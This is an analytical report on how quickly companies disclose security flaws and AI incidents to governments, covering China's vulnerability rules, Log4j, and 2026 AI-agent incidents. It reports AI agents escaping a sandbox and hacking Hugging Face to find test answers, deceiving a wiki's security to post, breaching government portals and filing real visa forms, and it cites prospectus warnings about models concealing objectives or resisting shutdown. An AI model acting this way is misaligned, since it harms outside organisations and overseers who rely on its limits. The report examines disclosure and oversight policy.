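The ministry's database for industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as factories, has a public list of companies that submit flaws in their own products. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms on it. They think more foreign firms comply than the list shows, because they could see only part of the system. Being listed doesn't show whether a firm reports every flaw, or how quickly.

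At least one foreign firm submitted flaws in its own products but said it received no reports in return of flaws that others had found in them. It also saw far fewer reports from China than before. This is one firm's account, but the published figures give it some support. The emergency team disclosed a few hundred control-system flaws a year in its database from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry isn't passing reports on to makers, since the team could have published the flaws once the makers had patched them. However, slow patching would also explain the drop.

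A broader count by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found no such fall. The think tank looked at the notes in which five large vendors thank people for reporting flaws, and tentatively found that the rule had no effect on reports from Chinese researchers, according to SC Magazine. That makes sense, because the rule still lets researchers tell the vendor. Its main change is that the vendor must then tell the ministry.

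The United States had no matching requirement when Cary and Del Rosso wrote, so a firm could report a flaw to Beijing without telling Washington. They oppose an American rule that would make firms also report such flaws to Washington, similar to the rule that makes carmakers report foreign recalls. They point out that firms patched flaws in about nine days in 2018 and 2019, and that the US government has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks in that time.

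Their argument is good for ordinary flaws but weaker for one like Meltdown, which took six months to fix. If China's rule had been in force in 2017 and Intel had complied, the Chinese ministry could have known about it for nearly all of that time while American officials knew nothing. With six months' notice, those officials could at least have prepared to protect the government's own computers.

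### Alibaba and Log4j

Log4j is a free program that records what a computer system does, and thousands of software packages include it. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. On 24 November 2021, less than three months after China's rules took effect, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business emailed Apache about a severe flaw in Log4j.

On 9 December the engineer warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese app WeChat, and Apache released a fixed version the next day. The Chinese government told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Alibaba notified the ministry on 13 December. That was 19 days after Alibaba told Apache and three days after the fix was released. A third party had already told the ministry on 9 December, according to a Reuters report cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

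Later that month the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, complaining that the company hadn't reported the flaw in time. Alibaba Cloud said that it hadn't at first realised how severe the flaw was, and promised to improve its compliance. But the rules only "encourage" companies to report flaws in other people's software (South China Morning Post, *Apache Log4j bug*). The ministry may have expected more from a partner, or it may interpret the rules more broadly than their wording suggests. The Board found no official public explanation, and the Chinese government didn't answer when the Board asked about a sanction.

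A US Homeland Security official said that Alibaba "did the right thing", CyberScoop reported. The Board worried that reports of Alibaba being sanctioned for telling Apache would deter other researchers from contacting software makers. But the rules allow researchers to tell an overseas maker, and the ministry's reported complaint was that Alibaba hadn't told the ministry. A firm that wanted to avoid the same punishment could keep telling the maker and also send the ministry a copy of the report.

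Alibaba's case shows foreign firms what the ministry expects, but it isn't evidence about foreign sales because China is Alibaba's home market. Losing a partnership for six months probably did Alibaba little harm, but a foreign supplier waiting for a Chinese licence could have much more to lose by displeasing the ministry.

### Following the sales list or obeying the law

In Senate testimony, Doshi (2024) distinguished between China's threats to withhold market access and its national security laws, both of which can create conflicts of interest for American firms. Early notices to large customers are a third case, because a firm may send them without pressure from any government. Different changes are likely to affect notices to Chinese customers and reports to the Chinese ministry, even though the two look much alike from Washington because someone in China learns of the flaw first in either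 case.

Suppose Aldane finds a security flaw in its ventilator software. It now sells in Corland, which has a two-day reporting rule.

| Change | Early notice to large customers | Report to Corland's ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in Corland double | Hospitals there hear earlier | Still within two days |
| Sales in Corland fall to almost nothing | Hospitals there hear with the public | Still within two days |
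| Corland repeals its rule | No change | The ministry hears with the public |
| Aldane leaves Corland | Stops | Stops |

Where the law compels a report, foreign-market dependence matters mostly because it makes leaving the country harder.

Japan would make a useful comparison with China. The rules issued by its industry ministry (METI), *ソフトウエア製品等の脆弱性関連情報に関する取扱規程* (2017), only recommend how people should deal with flaws. If a firm earned similar amounts in both countries but told the Chinese government within two days and the Japanese government months later, the law would be the most likely reason.

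Since September 2021, an early notice to a Chinese customer may also lead to a report to the ministry. A flaw in an Intel chip is also a flaw in the Lenovo computer that contains it, so if Intel warned Lenovo today, Lenovo would apparently have two days to report it. Lenovo said in 2018 that a nondisclosure agreement protected Intel's information, but such an agreement would be a weak defence against a legal duty to report. When Intel told its Chinese customers about Meltdown, China's government still relied on firms to volunteer such information.

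Microsoft's early-warning programme faces the same difficulty. It tells partners in many countries about significant flaws before releasing the patches, so that protection can spread quickly. In 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft restricted Chinese members' access. China's reporting rule would be reason enough for the restriction, so it doesn't show that a member had leaked anything. Proving a leak would require evidence that the attackers had details available only through the programme. Even then, a member that had passed a notice to the ministry might have believed the law required it.

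A company that doesn't give Chinese firms early notice of a security flaw in its products can keep the flaw from the Chinese government for longer. But people who depend on those firms for security, in China or elsewhere, may then have to wait longer for protection.

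## AI incidents in 2026: how soon each government was told

In 2026, AI companies discovered that their AI agents had got into other people's computer systems without permission. These agents are programs that work through a task by themselves, opening websites and running code. Most of the incidents happened while the companies were training or testing the agents. The affected systems belonged to firms and governments in several countries, so it is possible to compare how soon different governments heard about similar events.

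The companies were OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The notification lag can begin long after a break-in, because a company can't report one until somebody finds it in the logs.

| Incident | When the company learned | Who heard from it, and when | Made public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breach three organisations, from April | Probably late July | European Commission, by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic announced it |
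| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, 11 May to 2 July | Unclear | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September | Outside researchers found it |
| A Claude model files US visa forms, May and August | Unclear | US government, by October | October | Anthropic announced it |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 24 September | The prime minister announced it |
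| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | 20 July | European Commission, by 21 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face detected it |
| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip, July | Late September | The police, early October | October | Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites, summer | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI announced it |
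| Gemini hacks three companies | Unclear | Unclear | After nearly two months | A newspaper asked Google |

It is unclear when the company learned of half of these incidents, so outsiders can't calculate a notification lag for them. The Medicare case has by far the best records.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the site. The breach happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

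Most of what follows comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) includes the Guardian's account of when Services Australia contacted OpenAI and when it told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency.

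| Australian date | Event | Days since OpenAI's record |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 0 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a Services Australia mailbox at 2.42am | 29 |
| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail in a daily check | 30 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Signals Directorate | 34 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 38 |
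| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 41 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 43 |

OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those 43 days, and the Australian government for the other 14. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. Still, Albanese had good reason to complain that OpenAI took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The portal had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a government server, and OpenAI knew about it for 29 days before the people who could fix it did.

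OpenAI sent its five-paragraph message to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The company described a "security vulnerability" and wrote that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. A researcher would report a flaw in someone else's software this way under coordinated disclosure, and a security team might write like that out of habit. But OpenAI was also reporting a break-in by its own agent. Intentionally or not, the wording came close to playing that down, because a busy reader could have taken the message for a routine bug report.

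OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a later Vietnamese report in Báo Mới based on an American gadget site, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. This is weak evidence, but if the report is right, OpenAI still had the facts wrong after a month of checking.

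### OpenAI's apology and its reasons

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future." The company named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI also promised a task force with independent Australian experts, and credits from one of its funds to help defend critical infrastructure.

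A parliamentary committee on AI held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Jo Briskey, the committee's chair, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

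Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the people affected, but had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his evidence and gives figures for the review that found the breach, in which OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than $500,000 a day.

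The size of that review is a good explanation for the eight weeks OpenAI took to discover the breach, but a much weaker one for the 29 days it then took to report it. The company may have needed some of that time to confirm that the agent had reached a real server, and it had many other incidents to sort through. But OpenAI said it had waited so that it could give agencies a detailed account, and it then sent five paragraphs and an offer of a briefing, when it could have sent something very similar in August.

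Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't e-mailed. In the recall model's terms, the probability of detection was low, and the penalty for hiding the breach would also have been small because Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI incidents. A firm that cared only about detection and penalties would have kept quiet. OpenAI told Services Australia anyway, which counts against the idea that it meant to hide the incident permanently.

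OpenAI may have thought exposure was more likely than Kwon's answer implies. On 4 September, six days before the e-mail, outside researchers had published evidence of OpenAI agents misbehaving on a German website. There is no evidence that this made the company send the e-mail sooner, but by then it could hardly have assumed that no outsiders were examining its agents' behaviour.

### Hugging Face and the European Commission

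OpenAI searched its logs because of a July attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had confined them to a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to have no internet access. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent escaped on 9 July, during the evaluation, by using an unknown flaw in network software. The models then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

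Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI dated its discovery to 20 July, about a day before it told the public.

OpenAI told the European Commission even sooner. An official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). A foreign regulator therefore heard about an attack on an American company within about a day of OpenAI working out what had happened.

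Anthropic's incidents came to light because of OpenAI's. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had got into the systems of outside organisations. A setup error had left the test environments connected to the internet, and Claude got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests went back to April. If Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's announcement, it took at most nine days to find the breaches, brief the Commission and tell the public.

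The early notices didn't satisfy EU regulators. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the makers of large AI models, judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Hardwareluxx, relaying Euronews, reported that the Commission found what both companies had volunteered inadequate. OpenAI was slower to notify the Australian government, which complained about the delay. A company can address both complaints by sending a short warning at once and a full report later.

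### The German wiki

Before they attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been active on DseWiki, a site that German software developers edit together. Between 11 May and 2 July, they used it to store results, send each other answers and leave hints for later agents. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

The agents had permission only to read the site, but they deceived its security systems in order to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. On 7 September, three days after the researchers published their findings, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but wouldn't say when it had arrived.

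If OpenAI reported the wiki to the Commission in August, it did so before anyone outside the company had exposed the problem, and while it was still telling Australia nothing. If it reported after 4 September, the researchers probably forced it to. The public record is consistent with either, and the Commission could settle the question by publishing the date it received the report.

### Incidents in the United States

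To tell whether OpenAI was slow with Australia because Australia is foreign, we need to know how AI companies treat American victims. In the clearest example, an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, between a few days and two weeks later. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the police complained that the incident took about two months to detect and report, and that most of this time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew.

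Anthropic also had a warning that OpenAI lacked. On 24 September, at about the time Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip, Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay. Any company that found an incident that week knew that a delay would draw criticism.

In another test, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and made it public in October, but Hoefer doesn't say when the company first noticed. It may have noticed the May applications that month and not disclosed them for months, or it may have found all 20 in a search of old logs in September and reported them fairly promptly.

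OpenAI's agents also probed US government sites. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed these summer incidents shortly before it paused the training of its latest models. This is the closest match to the Australian case, since the company, season and kind of victim were the same. The public in both countries heard within about a day of each other, but the comparison depends on when the American agencies heard, which is unclear.

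Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run at an outside lab. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. It is unclear how much of that delay was Google's, because the lab may have been slow to notice the hacks or to report them to Google.

### Did foreign governments hear later?

Only four of the notices have dates good enough to compare.

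| Who heard | From whom | Lag after the company learned |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, about Hugging Face | OpenAI | About a day |
| European Commission, about three breaches | Anthropic | Probably nine days at most |
| Philadelphia police | Anthropic | A few days to two weeks |
| Services Australia | OpenAI | At least 29 days |

OpenAI sent both the fastest and the slowest notice to a foreign government, so whether a government is foreign can't fully explain how soon it was told. The delays provide no good evidence that AI companies tell other countries later than their own.

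The events weren't quite alike, though. Hugging Face was the victim of an attack it had already announced, and OpenAI could expect people to trace the attackers. Nobody in Australia had noticed anything. The Commission was a regulator rather than the owner of a hacked system, and it would gain the power to fine both companies on 2 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's notice and three days after Anthropic's announcement. Both companies had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models, which commits them to report safety incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Australia had no such code and couldn't fine the companies.

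OpenAI was no slower to tell the EU than Australia, though the EU is presumably a much bigger market for it. This is evidence against the simple theory that companies hide bad news where they have the most revenue to lose. A more careful version of the theory is still plausible, as it was for the drug labels of the 1970s, because EU fines rise with a company's sales.

On the documents test, OpenAI's stated reason for the Australian delay was that it wanted more facts. No internal memo seems to have come out that would confirm or contradict this, and the papers tabled in Canberra are mostly the government's own. Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, reports that Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. This is the closest thing to a clue about a commercial motive. Australia's government is keen for American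 AI companies to invest there, so Altman might not have wanted to raise an embarrassing subject, but he might equally not have known about one entry in a review of billions of test and training runs.

Weak rules and disorganisation each explain the Australian delay at least as well as commercial dependence does. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI needed to go through "all the right channels" in future, which suggests that in August it had no settled procedure for telling a government that its software had broken in. Intel and Google seem to have had the same problem with Meltdown.

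OpenAI could provide a much better test with a list showing the country of each organisation it notified, the day it found the incident and the day it sent the notice. It has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents of this kind, and many of these notices presumably came from the same review. Comparing them would hold the company and the period constant. If American organisations heard in a week and foreign ones in a month, the difference would be hard to explain by confusion alone.

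### What the law required

US federal law does not generally require companies to report dangerous behaviour by their AI, according to a Reuters explainer of 16 September carried by CNA. Three states have passed their own reporting laws. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the beginning of 2027.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury |
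| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| White House task force's demand | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately |

Most incidents fall outside the strict reporting deadlines because they don't meet the definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies these conditions to the Hugging Face attack and concludes that the state laws arguably didn't cover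 it. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every means available to pass the test. The condition about catastrophe was the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

If the attack in which AI agents escaped a sandbox and broke into another company doesn't qualify, the other incidents are unlikely to. The agents on the German wiki deceived the site's security systems, but the law covers deceiving the developer. No one has reported physical harm from the visa forms or the false police tip. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout has clearly met the law's threshold.

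More general laws don't fill the gap. All 50 states require companies to report leaks of certain personal data, but most of the known attacks exposed none. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That rule may soon apply to Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares to the public. The deadline would still start only when the company made that decision, as it does with recalls.

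Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is broader, though people dispute by how much. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it does if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. Even on that reading, the Act probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell anybody about a health portal in Australia.

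California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The EU's limit for makers of large AI models is much higher, at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

Suppose a company has a turnover of $30 billion, and reporting an incident would cost it $50 million in lost business. If the only penalty for hiding the incident were California's $1 million, then under the recall model the company would conceal it whenever the probability of detection was below 98%. With the largest EU fine, $900 million, that threshold would fall to about 5%. This exaggerates the difference, because a cover-up in California also leads to lawsuits and bad press, and regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective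 orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

The EU has also made hidden incidents more likely to be discovered. Its AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool for people who work for or with makers of large AI models. An engineer in San Francisco could use it to tell the EU about an incident in Sydney, much as Hyundai's engineer took his papers from Korea to the United States.

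All these rules share a weakness, which is that a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. OpenAI spends a great deal on searching its logs, and what it found led a prime minister to rebuke it in September. A company that never looked would have had nothing to tell Australia. Polinsky and Shavell's argument about testing applies here, and the remedy would be to require companies to monitor what their agents do.

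A report to one government can also reach others. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed an agreement to protect it. A report to the Commission about an escaped agent could then reach the Australian or US government. That would help governments with no reporting law, but a company that wanted to tell only the Commission might write a vaguer report, or think harder about whether the incident was really "serious".

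### Calls for immediate notice

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can qualify without harming anyone outside the company, so the visa applications probably would. The guidance also covers near-misses.

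According to Hoefer, a candid incident report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety agency. Companies' lawyers may therefore want to check every sentence before the report goes out, which takes time. To avoid this delay, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a bare notice at once and the details after they have dealt with the incident.

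On 13 October, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the large AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, replied two days later with a promise to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred. He didn't commit to a number of days, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether the government would set a timeline.

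Lehane argued that some governments prefer a deep analysis while others want to know "as soon as we know", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He is probably right, but a company that isn't sure what a government prefers can ask, and asking would itself notify that government. OpenAI also lets affected organisations decide whether to be named, so the public may get only a general description even after a prompt private warning.

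Anthropic opened an office in Singapore the day after Shanmugam spoke and signed an agreement with the government that includes incident response. OpenAI is trying to get more Singaporean agencies to use its security programme. Neither company could easily refuse to discuss incidents with a government it was courting. This is a small example of how wanting to sell in a foreign market can make a firm more open, at least in what it promises.

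In Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called a meeting of the AI Office's scientific advisers on 9 October and later confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. So far it seems to consist of requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests on the same subjects on 29 August without naming the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so these could be the same requests. Some news reports on the German wiki mention requests to more than 30 AI companies, but those requests were about copyright and training data. The Commission hasn't announced any breach of the Act.

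On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour and changes to criminal law, the Ukrainian news site UA.News reported. The government is considering setting up an AI safety body and making companies criminally liable for failing to prevent certain offences, with legislation planned for 2027. OpenAI told the October hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

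The wording of any Australian reporting law will matter more than the number of days it allows. If the deadline ran from when a company was confident that an incident had occurred, the standard Lehane offered Singapore, OpenAI could argue that it complied by writing on 10 September. If it ran from when an employee first recorded the break-in, a three-day deadline would have expired in mid-August.

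## AI companies' foreign revenue and what they publish about safety

Testing whether AI companies tell a government less when they earn more in its country requires revenue figures for that country, and few are public. The most useful are in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on an earlier confidential version, reported that the United States accounted for nearly two thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion. That leaves roughly $1.6 billion from abroad.

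People outside the United States make up a much larger share of Claude's users than of its revenue. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80% of consumer use came from outside the country, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). The usage and revenue figures can both be right because subscriptions brought in only $789 million that year, while customers who pay by use brought in about $3.8 billion. If 80% of subscription revenue was foreign, about a quarter of the pay-by-use revenue would also have to be foreign to match the overall revenue split, though this is a rough check because businesses also buy subscriptions. The revenue split may also count as American some use of Claude that customers resell abroad, as Aldane's distributor did with its ventilators.

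The 2025 split may already be out of date, because Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times its revenue in all of 2025. It was $16.3 billion in the first half, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, and almost $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

A few large customers may matter more to Anthropic than any foreign country. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its 2025 revenue, so losing either one would have reduced revenue about as much as losing a third of its foreign sales. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report that five customers provided roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

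Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about 51% of its revenue outside the United States in 2024, according to its annual report, though most of that revenue came from advertising. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much of its revenue is foreign. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes chatbots and video generators, earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing.

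### When the home government closes the foreign market

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of the prospectus's statements about China, reports that Anthropic cut off all customers, including Americans, and restored access once the department lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged leaders at that month's G7 summit to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Martin, a business reporter at Deutsche Welle.

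A government's power over its AI companies' foreign sales gives them a reason to play down how dangerous a model is, even when they are speaking only to that government. Anthropic had been open about Mythos's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. It is unclear how much Anthropic's statements contributed to the order, but another company could easily conclude that similar openness would put its foreign sales at risk.

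Anthropic didn't obviously disclose less afterwards. It announced its models' break-ins in July and the visa applications in October. But outsiders can't see any reports it decided not to publish, and a few months at one company is limited evidence.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. It also says that its measures for complying with export rules haven't always worked, and that it has voluntarily disclosed some breaches. IANS quotes the prospectus as saying that future chip controls could "constrain our international expansion".

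### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic says in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also describes models that might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

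Some of the warnings concern whether Anthropic can tell if its products are safe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned with its intentions "may decline" because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. Claude also does a growing share of the company's safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

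The political risks in the filing come mostly from the United States. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic would not agree to let the military use it for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. The company told investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or switch to other providers. It also warned that an accident at another AI company could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

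Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thinks it understates how much the company would give up for safety. But Nolan called its warnings perhaps the wildest that any company going public had made.

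The two assessments of Anthropic's prospectus are based on different comparisons. The prospectus is alarming compared with SpaceX's, but its statement that AI "could" destroy humanity is rather mild compared with Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance. Mowshowitz's comparison is better for judging whether Anthropic softens its message for investors, because it compares the company's statement with its own CEO's. But investors everywhere read the same prospectus, so any softening isn't evidence that foreign sales affect what Anthropic discloses.

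### Why lawyers write a prospectus differently

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus contains an important false statement or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't vouch for the contents of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

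Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the offering that closed on 20 November. Suppose Anthropic had hidden a hazard from them in the prospectus, and the share price fell to $73 when it came to light. If the hazard explained the whole fall and the investors still held their shares, they could claim about $11 billion. By comparison, the largest EU fine, 3% of turnover, would be about $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

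This liability encourages a company to list every danger it can think of, since a warning may defeat a later lawsuit and does little harm when every new issuer gives dozens. It also encourages the company to say these dangers "could" occur, but a company can't safely use that word for something that has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, under a related law, over reports that treated security failures as a future risk after Google had already found one in its social network. The threat of such lawsuits may be one reason the filing describes actual events, such as the June restrictions.

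It may also have affected when Anthropic told the public about its models' false police tip and visa applications. Anthropic disclosed them in October, weeks before it sold shares. Pressure from governments could equally explain the timing.

AI companies publish a safety report with most major models to describe the tests they ran and what the model did. A false report can still lead to legal action against the company, and California's SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But investors don't buy shares based on a safety report alone, and shareholders who sue over one generally have to show that the company knew it was wrong or acted recklessly.

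A prospectus also only has to cover what matters to investors. If Aldane's valve stuck in a country that provided 0.1% of its revenue, its lawyers might reasonably leave the problem out, but they would have to mention it if the country provided 30%. Greater dependence on a foreign market can therefore lead a firm to tell investors more about hazards there, even though it also gives the firm a reason to tell the hospitals less.

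### Transparency grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on six subjects, including information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company on each subject from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts could weigh the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are secret.

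The revenue figures below come from the Reuters report on Anthropic and from the 2024 annual reports of Alphabet and Meta.

| Company | Revenue from abroad | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A little over a third | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | No public split | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | About 51% (all of Alphabet) | B- | C |
| Meta | About 62%, not counting Canada | D+ | D+ |
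| Z.ai | Minority | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Minority (all of Alibaba) | D | D- |
| xAI | No separate figure | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No public split | D- | F |
| Mistral | No public split | D- | F |

Among the three American companies with figures, those with a larger foreign share of revenue got lower grades for information sharing. This is weak evidence that foreign sales make AI companies secretive, because three companies would line up in exactly this order by chance one time in six. The two Chinese companies that earn most of their money at home also don't fit the pattern, since they got lower grades than all three.

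The companies also differ in many other ways that could affect disclosure. Anthropic was founded largely out of concern about AI's dangers, while Meta sells advertising and Alibaba runs online marketplaces. Some release models for anyone to download. They also have different home governments, though Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. With nine companies and at least as many differences, no statistical method could isolate the effect of revenue. Causation could also run the other way, as it could for the disclosure scores of firms that did business in the United States.

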